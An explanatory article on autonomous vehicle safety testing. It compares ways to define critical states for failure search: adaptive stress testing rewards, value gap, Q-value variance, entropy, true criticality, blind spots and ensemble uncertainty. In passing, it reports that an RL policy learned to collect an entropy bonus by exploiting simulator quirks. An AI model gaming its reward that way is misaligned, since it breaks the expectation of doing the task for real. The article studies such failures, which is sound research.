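# Defining critical states in autonomous vehicle safety testing: the vehicle's own value function, the traffic scene and human judgement

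## How does simulated testing search for failures?

Autonomous vehicle safety testing means finding out how a self-driving system fails, so that its developers can fix the fault or decide that the system is not ready for the road. Developers test on public roads, on closed tracks and in simulation, where a computer simulates the road, the other traffic and often the sensors. The driving software being tested is the *system under test*, and the vehicle it drives is the *ego vehicle*. Song, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, describe scenario-based testing as a widely used approach in which the tester sets up a particular situation, such as a car cutting in on a highway, and usually runs it in a simulator.

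Nearly all driving is uneventful, and testers can run only a limited number of simulations, so they need a rule for picking out the moments that matter for safety. Researchers call these moments *critical states*, but they define them differently. One definition uses the driving software's own estimates of how valuable its actions are. Others are based on measurements of the surrounding traffic, or are learned from simulated scenes that people have marked as dangerous. How useful each definition is depends on the search that uses it.

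### Why random driving finds so little

The obvious way to test a car's safety is to drive it and count the crashes. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND Corporation, 2016) calculates how many miles this would take. If a car has a probability F of a fatal crash in each mile, it completes n miles without one with probability (1 − F)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the car is no worse than human drivers, n must be large enough that a car exactly as bad as the human average would have less than a 5% chance of completing n miles without a fatal crash. At the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the car would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal crash, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of round-the-clock driving. Estimating its fatality rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles. These distances have hardly changed since, as the American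 rate for 2025 was 1.10, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026).

Waymo, which runs a driverless ride-hailing service in several American cities, has now covered almost the first of these distances, reporting 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It reports 0.01 crashes with serious injury or worse per million miles, or about three in total, against a human benchmark of 0.21 per million miles. So few serious crashes give engineers little evidence of how the system fails. The data also come from a service already open to the public, which is too late for a test meant to decide whether to open it.

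Simulated testing is cheaper than road testing and hurts nobody, but failures are still rare in simulation. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested the planner of a commercial self-driving truck, the part of the software that picks its path. Another vehicle cut in ahead, and the simulator added random error to the truck's estimate of where that vehicle was. In 2,000 runs, which took 26 hours, the truck never hit it. A simple textbook driver model crashed in 40.1% of its runs. Random testing can therefore find failures easily in a poor driver but may find none in a good one. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) attributes the difficulty to the combination of rare dangerous events and driving scenes with too many dimensions to check every possibility.

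Testers steer the simulation towards failures, but their goals vary. An overview from the Stanford AI Lab separates falsification, which means finding any failure, from finding the most likely failure and from estimating the probability that some failure will occur. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) estimates the probability that a continuous measure of safety drops below a threshold in standard traffic. *Adaptive stress testing* (AST), the method used in the main experiment on critical states, searches for the most likely failure.

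### States, rewards and Q-values

AST and much driving software use the mathematics of sequential decisions. For example, software driving a car in the middle lane of a three-lane highway picks one of five actions at each time step: change lane to the left, change lane to the right, idle (keep lane and speed), accelerate or brake. The *state* is everything that affects what happens next, chiefly the positions and speeds of the ego vehicle and its neighbours. After each action, the scene moves to a new state, partly by chance, and the software receives a number called the *reward*. The states, the actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another and the rewards together make up a *Markov decision process*. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to choose an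 action in each state.

Suppose the car earns 1 point for every step at full speed and 0.5 for a slow one, while a collision costs 10 points and ends the drive. A sensible policy maximises the total and not the next point. Later rewards usually count for a little less, shrunk by a discount factor γ for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a car that drives at full speed for ever collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 10. The *value function* V(s) is this expected total for a given policy starting from state s. The *Q-value* Q(s, a) is the expected total if the car first takes action a and only then follows the policy:

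Q(s, a) = expected immediate reward + γ × expected value of the next state

In another scene, a slow truck is just ahead of the car, another car is alongside on the left and the right lane is clear. Moving right keeps the car at full speed and has a Q-value of 10. Braking earns a reward of 0.5 now, and the car can still move right one step later, so braking has a Q-value of 0.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.5. Moving left, idling and accelerating all end in a collision, and each has a Q-value of −10. A policy that picks the action with the highest Q-value moves right.

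Real driving software has no such table and must estimate the numbers from experience. A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that makes these estimates, and Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023) tested one in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*. The first candidate measure of criticality is the *value gap*, the difference between the best Q-value and the average one.

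### Adaptive stress testing, step by step

Adaptive stress testing (AST) adds a second decision-maker, which controls the car's surroundings and earns the most reward when the car fails. Its rewards and Q-values are separate from those of the driving policy.

Adaptive stress testing began in aviation. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) applied it to a prototype of ACAS X, software that tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft, and found several categories of near mid-air collision. Their results contributed to the system's certification case. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) applied the method to cars, using a deliberately simple scene in which a car approaches a crosswalk as one or two pedestrians cross.

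The simulator contains the system under test, the other road users and the physics. It can remain a black box, because the search needs only three calls:

- *Initialise* puts the scene back to its starting state.
- *Step* applies one environment action, lets the system under test respond, and moves the simulation on by one tick. In the standard version it returns the probability of the transition and a flag for failure.
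- *IsTerminal* checks whether the run is over, either because a failure has occurred or because the time limit T has passed.

An *environment action* is whatever the tester lets the search control. In the crosswalk example, it consists of each pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of that pedestrian's position and speed. In Du and Driggs-Campbell's highway example, it consists of a command to each of the eight vehicles nearest the ego vehicle. The tester also defines a set of failure states, E, such as every state in which the ego vehicle has hit something.

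A *solver* then runs the scene repeatedly. It proposes environment actions, receives rewards and shifts its later proposals towards actions that scored well, until it finds a *failure trajectory*, a sequence of states that ends in E. Some solvers train a neural network to produce the actions. Others use Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible action sequences and explores the promising branches more. If the actions determine everything random in the scene, the solver can still work when the simulator's state is hidden. It can label each state by the actions that led to it, because replaying them from the start returns the simulation to the same point.

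### The standard reward

Everything the search finds depends on what the solver gets paid for. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, set out the standard form:

| Situation | Reward |
|---|---|
| The run has reached a failure state in E | 0 |
| Time has run out without a failure | −α − βf(s) |
| Any other step | −g(a) − ηh(s) |

Apart from the optional heuristics, no term in the reward is positive, so the solver can only try to keep its penalties small. The constant α is a large penalty for a run that ends without a failure, and βf(s) adds a penalty that varies among those runs. In the crosswalk scenario, α was 10,000 and the added penalty was 1,000 times the final distance in metres between car and pedestrian. A run that ended 2 metres short of a collision therefore received a penalty of 12,000, and one that ended 5 metres short received 15,000.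 Almost every run early in training ends without a failure, so without this term the solver would have little information about how to get closer to one.

The step cost g(a) grows as the environment action becomes less likely. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer recommend making it proportional to log P(a), where P(a) is the probability of the action. Given the minus sign in the table, g(a) has to be −log P(a), or the formula would favour unlikely events. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, so the sum of the step costs over a run is the negative log-probability of the whole trajectory. A single one-in-a-thousand swerve by a neighbouring vehicle adds about as much to the total as ten consecutive actions that each had an even chance, because (½)¹⁰ is roughly one in a thousand.

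If α is large enough, any crash scores higher than any run without one, however improbable the crash. Among crashes, more likely ones score higher. The most likely failure therefore earns the highest possible reward, and its probability is an upper bound on that of every other individual failure. The total probability of a crash can be considerably higher, because it is the sum over all failures, including many that may be only slightly less likely. The bound also does not hold if the solver has found only a local optimum. Koren and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, as well as the need for accurate models of all the other road users.

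The last term, ηh(s), is an optional heuristic that the solver receives at every step. In the standard version, it is a training aid.

### How the method performs now

AST finds crashes very efficiently, but not necessarily the right ones. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) observed that it tends to find collisions that no driver could have avoided, such as a pedestrian walking into a stationary car, and then to find the same kind again. They tried to fix this by changing the reward. One version used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas for safe distances and proper responses.

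The commercial truck is the hardest test so far. After 1,000 training runs, AST produced a collision in 94.6% of 300 further runs, where random sampling had produced none in 2,000. Warner and colleagues also tried diffusion-based failure sampling, which trains a generative model on the disturbances that brought the truck closest to a collision, samples new ones and repeats. It produced only nine collisions in 300 runs, but they were more varied than AST's, which had collapsed into a few similar patterns. The diffusion method's collisions were also likelier, with an average log-probability of about −1,491 against −2,870 for AST, even though AST's reward is meant to favour likely failures. AST's tuning may be partly responsible, since a smaller α gave likelier but fewer collisions.

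Other recent work applies the method to ships and language models. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) use it to test a vessel's collision-avoidance software by steering several other ships at once. In *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations*, Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues (2025) search for the prompt wordings and sensor set-ups that make a language model plan with high uncertainty or crash.

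AST is one of many approaches to simulated testing. *Dynasto* (2026) combines reinforcement learning, which controls the hostile traffic, with an evolutionary search over the starting conditions. Song and colleagues survey 91 studies that use generative models, including language and diffusion models, mostly to write, alter or reconstruct test scenarios.

### When the actions are commands

The likelihood term requires an estimate of how likely each environment action is. For continuous quantities, researchers can assume a bell curve. Koren and colleagues assumed that a pedestrian holds course on average, with accelerations distributed in a bell curve around zero. They penalized each action by its Mahalanobis distance, which is its distance from the average action in units of the usual spread. Warner and colleagues assumed a bell curve for sensor error without measuring their sensors. The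 curve widens with distance, and they treated it as the worst error that a sensor meeting its specification may have.

Neither device works on a highway where the actions are commands such as "change lane to the left" and "brake", because these have no average and no natural distance between them. A tester would need the actual probability of each command in each situation, and eight vehicles with five commands each have 5⁸ = 390,625 joint actions at every step.

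The eight vehicles do not act independently, so a short list of probabilities for each one is not enough, though it would be much simpler. If each driver brakes in 5% of time steps, assuming independence gives a chance of about 4 in 100 billion that all eight brake together, yet this happens whenever traffic bunches up. A search with a cost function based on that assumption would avoid an everyday situation because it would treat it as almost impossible.

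Du and Driggs-Campbell conclude that in such systems it "may be infeasible" to characterise the distribution or to find a stand-in for it. They are right to say "may", because Sitorus and colleagues note that the probabilities can come from experts or from data, and a rich enough record of real traffic might supply them. But most of those 390,625 combinations will never appear in the record for any given situation, so a tester who needs results soon has to put something else in the reward.

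Only the heuristic term, ηh(s), now guides the search between the start of a run and its end. A hand-made rule, such as the distance to the car ahead, could serve as this term, but it would direct the search towards the one kind of danger its designer had in mind. Du and Driggs-Campbell propose using a score for how critical the current state is, taken either from the ego vehicle's Q-values or from a classifier trained on human judgements of danger. Without a likelihood term, however, the solver does not favour plausible crashes over far-fetched ones, so the search targets whatever is bad under the chosen definition of a critical state, rather than the most likely failure.

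## How can a vehicle's own value function mark a state as critical?

Driving software that has learned Q-values already contains an estimate of how much each choice matters. The choice makes little difference to the rest of the drive if all the actions have nearly the same Q-value, but a mistake would make the drive much worse if one action has a high Q-value and the others have low ones. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) uses this idea to define a critical state as one in which it matters a great deal which action the robot takes.

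### Entropy and the value gap

Huang and colleagues gave two formulas, one for the policy and one for its Q-values. The policy formula applies to software that picks actions at random, with probability π(a|s) for action a in state s. *Entropy* measures how evenly the policy spreads these probabilities:

H(π(·|s)) = −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s)

Entropy is zero if the policy always picks the same action. With five actions it peaks at log 5, about 1.61, when each has a 20% chance. A state is critical if the entropy is below a threshold t:

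H(π(·|s)) < t

The formula for Q-values compares the best action with the average of all |A| available actions:

maxₐ Q(s, a) − (1/|A|) Σₐ Q(s, a) > t

The left-hand side is the value gap. The average Q-value is the car's expected return if it picks one action at random and then drives normally, so the gap is the expected loss in return from that one random action.

A car on an open road might have Q-values of 10 for idling, 10 for accelerating, 9 for braking and 9.5 for each lane change. The average is 9.6, so the gap between the best value and the average is 0.4. If the car ahead then brakes hard, the Q-values might become 8 for braking, 3 for each lane change, and 0 for idling and accelerating. The average drops to 2.8 and the gap rises to 5.2. The gap widens because the best value falls only from 10 to 8, while the values of every action except braking fall much further.

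Entropy also separates the two scenes. If the policy picks each action with a probability proportional to e^Q, its entropy is 1.55 on the open road, where it spreads its choices widely, and 0.09 behind the braking car, where it brakes 98.6% of the time.

Entropy can identify critical states only if the policy acts more randomly when its choice of action matters less. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards only results, so it can produce a policy that always takes the same action, even when the alternatives are almost as good. Such a policy has zero entropy everywhere, which makes every state critical. Huang and colleagues therefore trained their policies with soft actor-critic, which adds an entropy bonus to the reward so that the policy acts randomly wherever this barely reduces the reward for results. They still found the value gap more reliable, because a policy can learn to collect the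 entropy bonus by exploiting quirks of the simulator, such as the way it clips out-of-range actions.

Neither formula has a natural threshold. If a developer multiplies all rewards by ten, every gap grows tenfold. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem in their driving study by taking the most critical 10% of states. The gap also depends on the list of actions. If the developer adds five finer grades of braking, each with a Q-value of 8, the gap behind the braking car falls from 5.2 to 2.6, although nothing on the road has changed. So the value gap can rank the states of one system, but it is a poor way to compare systems with different rewards or actions.

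### A tool for deciding when to trust a robot

Huang and colleagues wanted to help people decide whether to use a robot and when to take over from it, not to find crashes. Nobody can inspect what a policy would do in every state, and a statistic such as a million miles without an accident doesn't show a passenger which situations the car cannot handle. Huang and colleagues therefore proposed showing people the policy's critical states and the action it takes in each.

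In a hypothetical example, a car's policy treats stopping as critical at a red light, at a crosswalk with a pedestrian on it and at an empty crosswalk. One passenger might refuse to ride because the policy is plainly wrong about the empty crosswalk. Another might accept the ride but stay ready to take over if a pedestrian steps into the road away from a crosswalk, because the policy's critical states include no such scene.

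Their first study used the video game Pong and divided 72 participants, recruited online, into six groups. Five groups each saw a set of critical states that the researchers had built by hand. One set was correct, one left out a critical state, two included a needless one (in a mild and a severe version), and one showed the policy taking a wrong action. The sixth group learned only that the policy won 95% of its games. People who saw a wrong action trusted the policy much less than people who saw the correct set (p < 0.0001). Missing and needless states made no significant difference to the ratings. Almost half of those who saw the correct set would have taken control at a critical moment, although they had seen the policy handle a similar one. The weak response to missing states is more worrying, because a missing state may be the only sign that the policy has overlooked a danger.

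The main study had 60 participants and used a simulated highway car that could only steer. Each participant judged two policies. The better one was trained for 10,000 iterations and crashed once every 700 time steps. The worse one was trained for 3,000 iterations, crashed once every 640 time steps and failed in a few simple traffic scenes. For each policy, one group saw ten critical states. The researchers chose these by sorting the most critical 10% of states into ten clusters and taking the most critical state from each. A second group watched the policy drive for one minute, and a third saw how it acted in random states.

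Participants then said how likely they would be to take control in various scenes. Only the group that had seen critical states was significantly more inclined to take control from the worse policy than from the better one (p = 0.001). This group's trust ratings also favored the better policy, but not significantly. The group was less inclined than the others to take control from either policy, which may be a drawback because one of the two fails in simple traffic.

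These small studies from 2018 test whether critical states help people judge a policy, not whether a high value gap correlates with danger. Huang and colleagues expected a policy's critical states to differ from a person's and treated the differences as evidence that the policy had learned the task badly. The gap is therefore useful for inspecting the policy, but a search that uses the gap as its reward inherits the policy's mistakes.

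### Variance instead of a gap

Spielberg and Azaria (2019), in *The Concept of Criticality in Reinforcement Learning*, described criticality as proportional to the variance of the optimal policy's Q-values across actions. They wanted to speed up learning, and based their approach on a driving instructor who tells a student to watch out without saying what to do. A human scores each state's criticality from 0 to 1. The learning algorithm adds up the scores along its path and updates an earlier estimate once they reach 1, so it skips quickly through stretches where the choice of action hardly matters.

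In *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning*, Spielberg and Azaria (2022) dropped the optimal policy from the definition of criticality because a human trainer seldom knows it. When no trainer is available, they suggested measuring criticality by the variance of Q-values, rescaled to between 0 and 1. In a toy road network, their method settled on the best route after about 1,000 episodes, compared with about 6,000 for standard Q-learning.

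Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2020), in *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return*, arrived at the same quantity from a different starting point. They asked how much uncertainty about the final total G disappears once the agent has chosen an action:

importance(s) = Var[G | s] − Eₐ[Var[G | s, a]]

The first term is the overall variance of the total from state s. The second is the variance that remains, on average, after the choice of action, and it reflects luck and later events. By the law of total variance, the difference is the variance of the expected totals, and the expected total after an action is its Q-value:

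importance(s) = Varₐ[Q(s, a)]

Karino and colleagues gave every action equal probability in this calculation and counted the top 10% of states as critical. They tested the measure on a maze with a single gap in a line of cliffs. The variance was highest in the gap, as it should be. The median time to learn the shortest path fell from 22,815 steps to 6,450 when the agent usually took its best known action in critical states and explored elsewhere.

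Variance ranks the two driving scenes in the same order as the value gap does, at 0.14 on the open road and 8.56 behind the braking car. But the two measures can disagree. Suppose four of five actions have a Q-value of 10 and the fifth, which leads to a crash, has a Q-value of −10. The variance is 64 and the value gap is 4. If instead only one action has a Q-value of 10 and the other four lead to the crash, the variance is still 64 but the value gap is 16. This is a serious defect in a safety measure, because variance cannot distinguish a state where only one action leads to a crash from a state where only one action avoids it.

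Spielberg and Azaria noticed a related difficulty. A driver on an empty, straight road could turn the wheel sharply and hit a wall, yet few people would call the moment critical. They proposed weighting each action by the probability that the agent will take it, so that a turn the agent almost never makes contributes almost nothing. But this weighting also gives a low score to emergencies for which the software predicts a good outcome. With the probabilities used above for entropy, the variance behind the braking car falls from 8.56 to 0.37 because the policy is nearly certain to brake.

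The same choice of weights explains a result that seems to contradict Huang and colleagues. In *CARL*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied language-model agents that answer questions by searching the web. They measured how critical a state was by resampling the agent's action and recording how much the final reward varied. Of 294 states, more than half had almost no effect on the outcome, and around 10% had a large one. The critical states had higher entropy than the rest (p = 0.002). Since Shen and colleagues draw the alternatives from the agent's own policy, a state in which the agent always does the same thing can never count as critical. A tester could reasonably use low entropy to find states where the software strongly favours one action, or high entropy to find states where it spreads probability across actions that may lead to different results.

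### Checking the estimates by simulation

All the measures computed from Q-values have a common weakness, which is that the estimates may be wrong. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, compared them with a quantity that they could measure. They define *true criticality* as the reward an agent loses, on average, if it takes n random actions in a row from time t and then returns to its policy π:

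c(t, n; π) = E[total reward under π] − E[total reward with n random actions from time t]

For n = 1, this equals the value gap if the Q-values are exact and the policy always takes the best action. Grushin and colleagues measure the loss in simulation rather than rely on the agent's own value estimates. They save the simulator's state, run the agent's policy from there, and then repeatedly return to the saved state to run it with random actions. They stop when the measured average loss is 95% likely to be within 0.2 of the true average.

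This is slow. Collecting the data for two Atari games, with two agents per game, took about a week on a desktop computer with one graphics card. Grushin and colleagues therefore pair true criticality with a *proxy*, a number that the agent can compute quickly as it runs. Their proxy is the highest Q-value minus the lowest or, for an agent without Q-values, the highest log-probability minus the lowest.

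Because the proxy is noisy, the researchers convert it into a *safety margin*, the number of random actions the agent can take while the expected loss stays within a chosen tolerance, with about 95% confidence. At one moment in each of 1,000 episodes, they recorded the proxy and the true criticality for 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 random actions. They used these records to build a table of the safety margin for each proxy value, which a monitoring program can consult instantly. On moments left out of the calculation, the loss exceeded the tolerance at most 7% of the time, close to the intended 5%.

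*Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from Pong. An agent that keeps the ball at the centre of its paddle can make some mistakes without losing the point, while one that catches the ball on the edge may lose the point after a single error.

Grushin and colleagues tested the margins on Beamrider, a game in which the player's ship shoots at enemies. For an agent trained with the A3C algorithm, 47% of losses came when the margin was in its lowest 5%. For an agent trained with APE-X, the figure was 22%. Chance would give 5%, so low margins do help predict losses. The researchers suggest that a human who supervised only 5% of decisions might prevent almost half of the A3C agent's losses. This is optimistic because they measured the margin just before the ship was destroyed, which leaves a supervisor almost no time to act. Even for the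 A3C agent, more than half of the losses came at higher margins.

True criticality can also be low when the agent is in serious danger, as Grushin and colleagues acknowledge. If the agent's policy is already leading it to destruction, random actions cannot make the outcome much worse. The proxy is often high at such moments because the agent has learned from similar situations that it handled better, so the proxy gives a more useful warning even though it is an inaccurate estimate of true criticality.

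### Small errors instead of random ones

Random actions are a crude model of how driving software fails. A car is more likely to brake slightly late than to swerve for no reason. Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026) make this objection in their work on robot arms, *Where Small Mistakes Matter*. They define criticality as the largest harm that a small, bounded change to the intended action can cause, and they train an adversary to find that change. When a robot picks up a hammer, their score peaks as the gripper lines up with the handle, while the value gap and the variance of Q-values peak only later, during contact.

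The researchers also used each measure to decide which moments a robot should concentrate on when learning from demonstrations. Averaged over four simulated tasks, the robot's success rates were:

| How the training weighted the states | Success rate |
|---|---|
| All states equally | 48.5% |
| By value gap | 46.0% |
| By variance of Q-values | 49.2% |
| By the harm a small error can do | 61.5% |

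In this test, the two older measures did no better than ignoring criticality. Ciftci and colleagues give two reasons. Both measures take into account actions that the robot would never take, and both need accurate Q-values for those actions, which the robot has learned least about. The second reason also applies to a car that has seldom accelerated towards a stationary truck. However, the test was of training, not failure search, and its task of grasping a hammer is very different from merging on a highway.

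Recent driving research has moved towards assessing whether the car can still recover from a dangerous state. The method in *XMind* (2026) starts from a saved state, tries each action under four traffic conditions, and then hands the car to one of several simple driving policies. An action is recoverable in a given condition if at least one of those policies avoids a collision. Like true criticality, this method uses saved states, but it counts collisions and does not depend on the car's own policy to finish the drive. *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (2026) describes learned estimates of feasibility and recoverability, which determine when a correction should override the original driving policy and when that policy can resume.

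### What each measure needs from the system

The measures give the same ranking in the two driving scenes but require very different access. The entropies assume probabilities proportional to e^Q, and the last row assumes that the Q-values are exact.

| Measure | Open road | Behind the braking car | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy (low means critical) | 1.55 | 0.09 | The probability of every action, from a policy whose randomness is meaningful |
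| Value gap | 0.4 | 5.2 | The Q-value of every action |
| Variance of Q-values | 0.14 | 8.56 | The Q-value of every action |
| Highest minus lowest Q-value | 1 | 8 | The Q-values of the best and worst actions |
| True criticality, n = 1 | 0.4 | 5.2 | A simulator that can return to a state, control of the ego vehicle's actions and a reward function |

Huang and colleagues say that their definitions work for black-box policies because they use only the outputs of the policy or the Q-function. The definitions don't require access to the network's inner workings, but they do require action probabilities or Q-values. A system that outputs only a steering angle or a planned path supplies neither, although adaptive stress testing would otherwise work on it. If the software has a value function V(s) but no Q-values, the tester can estimate them by simulating one step after each action. True criticality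 needs nothing from inside the software, but the tester must be able to override its actions. If the simulator cannot save a state, the tester can replay a deterministic run from the start instead.

A tester can also train a Q-function for a system that lacks one. Ciftci and colleagues had to do this to compute the value gap for their robots, which had learned by imitation. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a separate Q-value model for an already trained driving policy. The model has components for collisions, distance and other concerns. An added model's scores depend on the tester's data and choice of rewards, so a large gap may reflect a fault in that model rather than in the car.

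Where the Q-values exist, the value gap needs no human labels and takes almost no extra computation, because the software has already computed the numbers. This helps when a search has to score every step of thousands of simulated drives. The gap is also specific to the system under test and changes when the developers retrain the software. By contrast, one of the scores in *Mining the Long Tail* (2025) marks a moment as critical if a human expert did something rare, such as braking hard. That score requires only driving records, but it is the same for every system.

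The car that Du and Driggs-Campbell tested is an especially convenient case because its deep Q-network already supplies all the Q-values. They used the value gap, without a threshold, as one of their search rewards, although they doubted that it would lead the search to danger. The gap can be large when the car is following at a safe distance and small when a crash is already unavoidable.

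## When does the value function miss danger or see it where there is none?

Du and Driggs-Campbell give two counterexamples to the value gap. In the first, the ego vehicle follows another car at a safe distance, with cars on both sides. They give no Q-values for this scene, but plausible ones would be 10 for idling, 4 for braking, 1 for accelerating and 0 for each lane change. The average is 3, so the value gap is 7. The car whose leader brakes hard has a gap of only 5.2, so a search that uses the gap as its reward would score uneventful following higher than a real emergency.

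In the second counterexample, a collision is unavoidable. Braking might have a Q-value of 0.2, accelerating 0 and the other three actions 0.1 each. The average and the gap are then both 0.1. The gap on an open road is 0.4, so the open road gets a higher score than the moment before a crash.

The figures for the boxed-in car make the value gap look slightly worse than it is. At a safe following distance, the car can accelerate or brake for one step and then correct itself, so both actions might reasonably have a Q-value of 9.5. The average then rises to 5.8 and the gap falls to 4.2. The emergency now ranks higher, as it should, but the two blocked lane changes alone still make safe following score more than ten times as high as the open road.

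When a collision is unavoidable, the gap between the Q-values depends on the reward function. If every collision carries the same penalty, slowing from 100 km/h to 40 km/h before the impact brings no extra reward, and the Q-values are close together. If the penalty grew with the speed of impact, braking would have a much higher Q-value than accelerating.

The example also assumes that the software can identify a hopeless state, but learned Q-values may not be accurate enough for that. In the Beamrider tests by Grushin and colleagues, the Q-learning agent's safety margin at a tolerance of 0.5 averaged zero in the step before its ship was destroyed. A margin that low means that the highest and lowest Q-values were still far apart, although some of those losses may still have been avoidable at that point.

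### Whether the choice matters and whether the scene is dangerous

The value gap measures how much the choice of action matters. A tester looking for failures wants to know how dangerous the situation is. The answers often coincide, but they can differ in both directions:

| Scene | Q-values, highest first | Value gap | Does the choice matter? | Is it dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open road | 10, 10, 9.5, 9.5, 9 | 0.4 | Hardly | No |
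| Boxed in at a safe distance | 10, 4, 1, 0, 0 | 7 | Yes | No |
| Car ahead brakes hard | 8, 3, 3, 0, 0 | 5.2 | Yes | Yes |
| Collision unavoidable | 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0 | 0.1 | Hardly | Yes |

The boxed-in car is safe because its driver is very unlikely to swerve into a neighbour. The expected loss from a mistake is its probability multiplied by the number of points it would lose, and the value gap measures only the points. If the software acts at random once in 10,000 steps, the boxed-in car loses an average of 0.0007 points per step. If it does so once in ten steps, the average loss is 0.7 points and the scene is dangerous. A tester who doesn't know the error rate has good reason to check what the software does there, but a large gap is not evidence of danger by itself.

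A dangerous state is easy to confuse with one where the choice of action matters. Spielberg and Azaria include black ice and dense fog among their examples of critical traffic situations. But on black ice, steering and braking may barely change the car's path. The Q-values would then be close together, so the state would count as uncritical under their own variance-based definition.

Huang and colleagues sort the errors by comparing the states that are critical for the policy with those that are critical for the person judging it. A false positive is a state that is critical only for the policy, such as when a car treats it as critical to slow down even though there is plenty of room ahead. A false negative is critical only for the person, such as when a car has not learned that it must stop at a red light. In their highway study, the worse policy's critical states included false positives,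 while all of the better policy's looked reasonable.

Better training could correct the wrong Q-values that make a car slow down needlessly, but the boxed-in car's Q-values are already right, and even a perfect driver would produce the same result. A person would agree that it matters a great deal whether the boxed-in car stays in its lane, so the state is a false positive only if the person judges danger instead of the importance of the choice. Training can also correct some false negatives by teaching a car about red lights, but others will remain because accurate Q-values are always close together when nothing can prevent a crash.

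### Hazards that the system never learned

False negatives caused by poor learning are a serious problem for testing, because testers most need to find the hazards a system has failed to learn. The Q-values are the tested system's own estimates, so they may not guide a search towards these hazards.

In *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018) study agents that make unexpected errors because their training simulator differs from the real world. Their example is a car trained in a simulator without emergency vehicles. If its inputs have no feature that distinguishes an ambulance, the car receives the same input whether or not one is on the road, so its Q-values and the value gap are also the same. Further training in that simulator cannot teach it to tell the two scenes apart.

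In Du and Driggs-Campbell's experiment, the value function can miss some danger because the network they tested receives the positions and speeds of only the five nearest vehicles, while the search steers the nearest eight. The sixth-nearest vehicle can therefore brake or swerve without changing any Q-value until it becomes one of the nearest five.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues call a simulator state a *blind spot* if the agent's action there would be unacceptable in at least one real situation that looks the same to it. A state can therefore be a blind spot even after many good outcomes, and one bad outcome is enough to prove it. They have a person, or a system with better sensors, demonstrate the task or correct the agent, and then train a classifier on this feedback. In two games, the classifier predicted blind spots better than the baseline methods. Corrections were informative because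 they concerned the agent's own actions, while good demonstrations sometimes avoided the states where the agent would fail. The method assumes that blind spots correlate with something the agent can observe. For example, a car that cannot recognise an ambulance may still detect a large vehicle of an unusual colour.

A hazard can also be visible but unfamiliar. In *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2020) trained software to drive a simulated truck on a one-way highway where the other vehicles had target speeds of 15 to 35 metres per second. They put a stopped vehicle 300 metres ahead of the truck and blocked the next lane with slower traffic. A standard deep Q-network braked too late and hit the stopped vehicle. In another test, a car approached from behind in the next lane at 55 metres per second,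 and the network changed lanes in front of it and caused a collision.

Hoel and colleagues also trained an ensemble of ten networks, which started from different random weights and learned from different samples of the experience. The ensemble made the same errors. It gave the highest Q-values to holding speed while the stopped vehicle was still far away, and to changing lanes in front of the speeding car. But the Q-values varied between networks, and the researchers measured this variation by dividing the standard deviation of the ten values by their mean. The result was about 0.01 in ordinary traffic, and they set 0.02 as the limit for a trustworthy action. The preferred action exceeded this limit in both hazards, so the truck braked instead and avoided both collisions. With oncoming traffic, which the training never included, the figure exceeded 0.2.

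Disagreement between networks is therefore a useful addition to the value gap, although using it doubles the training time from 36 to 72 hours. However, it measures unfamiliarity, and an unfamiliar scene can be harmless. It also cannot reveal the missing ambulance, because all ten networks would receive the same input as on an ordinary road.

Good overall performance does not guarantee good estimates either. One of the Pong agents tested by Grushin and colleagues averaged between 20 and 21 points out of a possible 21. But over part of its range, the spread in the agent's preferences between actions understated how much random actions would hurt its performance. An agent that nearly always chooses well may have had little incentive to learn how bad the alternatives are.

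### Using a low state value instead

The simplest repair is to use the value of the state itself and ignore the differences between actions. For a policy that always takes the best action, the state value is the highest Q-value. It is 10 on the open road, 10 for the boxed-in car, 8 behind the braking car and 0.2 when a collision is unavoidable. Using a low state value as the criterion therefore classifies both counterexamples correctly.

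A low state value can reflect slow driving rather than danger, because driving rewards usually depend on speed as well as safety. With the rewards and discount factor of the earlier highway example, a car permanently stuck behind a slow truck is safe but has a state value of 5, half that of a car at full speed. A fast car with a 25% chance of an immediate crash, penalised by 10 points, and a clear road otherwise has the same state value, since 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10 = 5. A search for low values could therefore return many harmless traffic jams.

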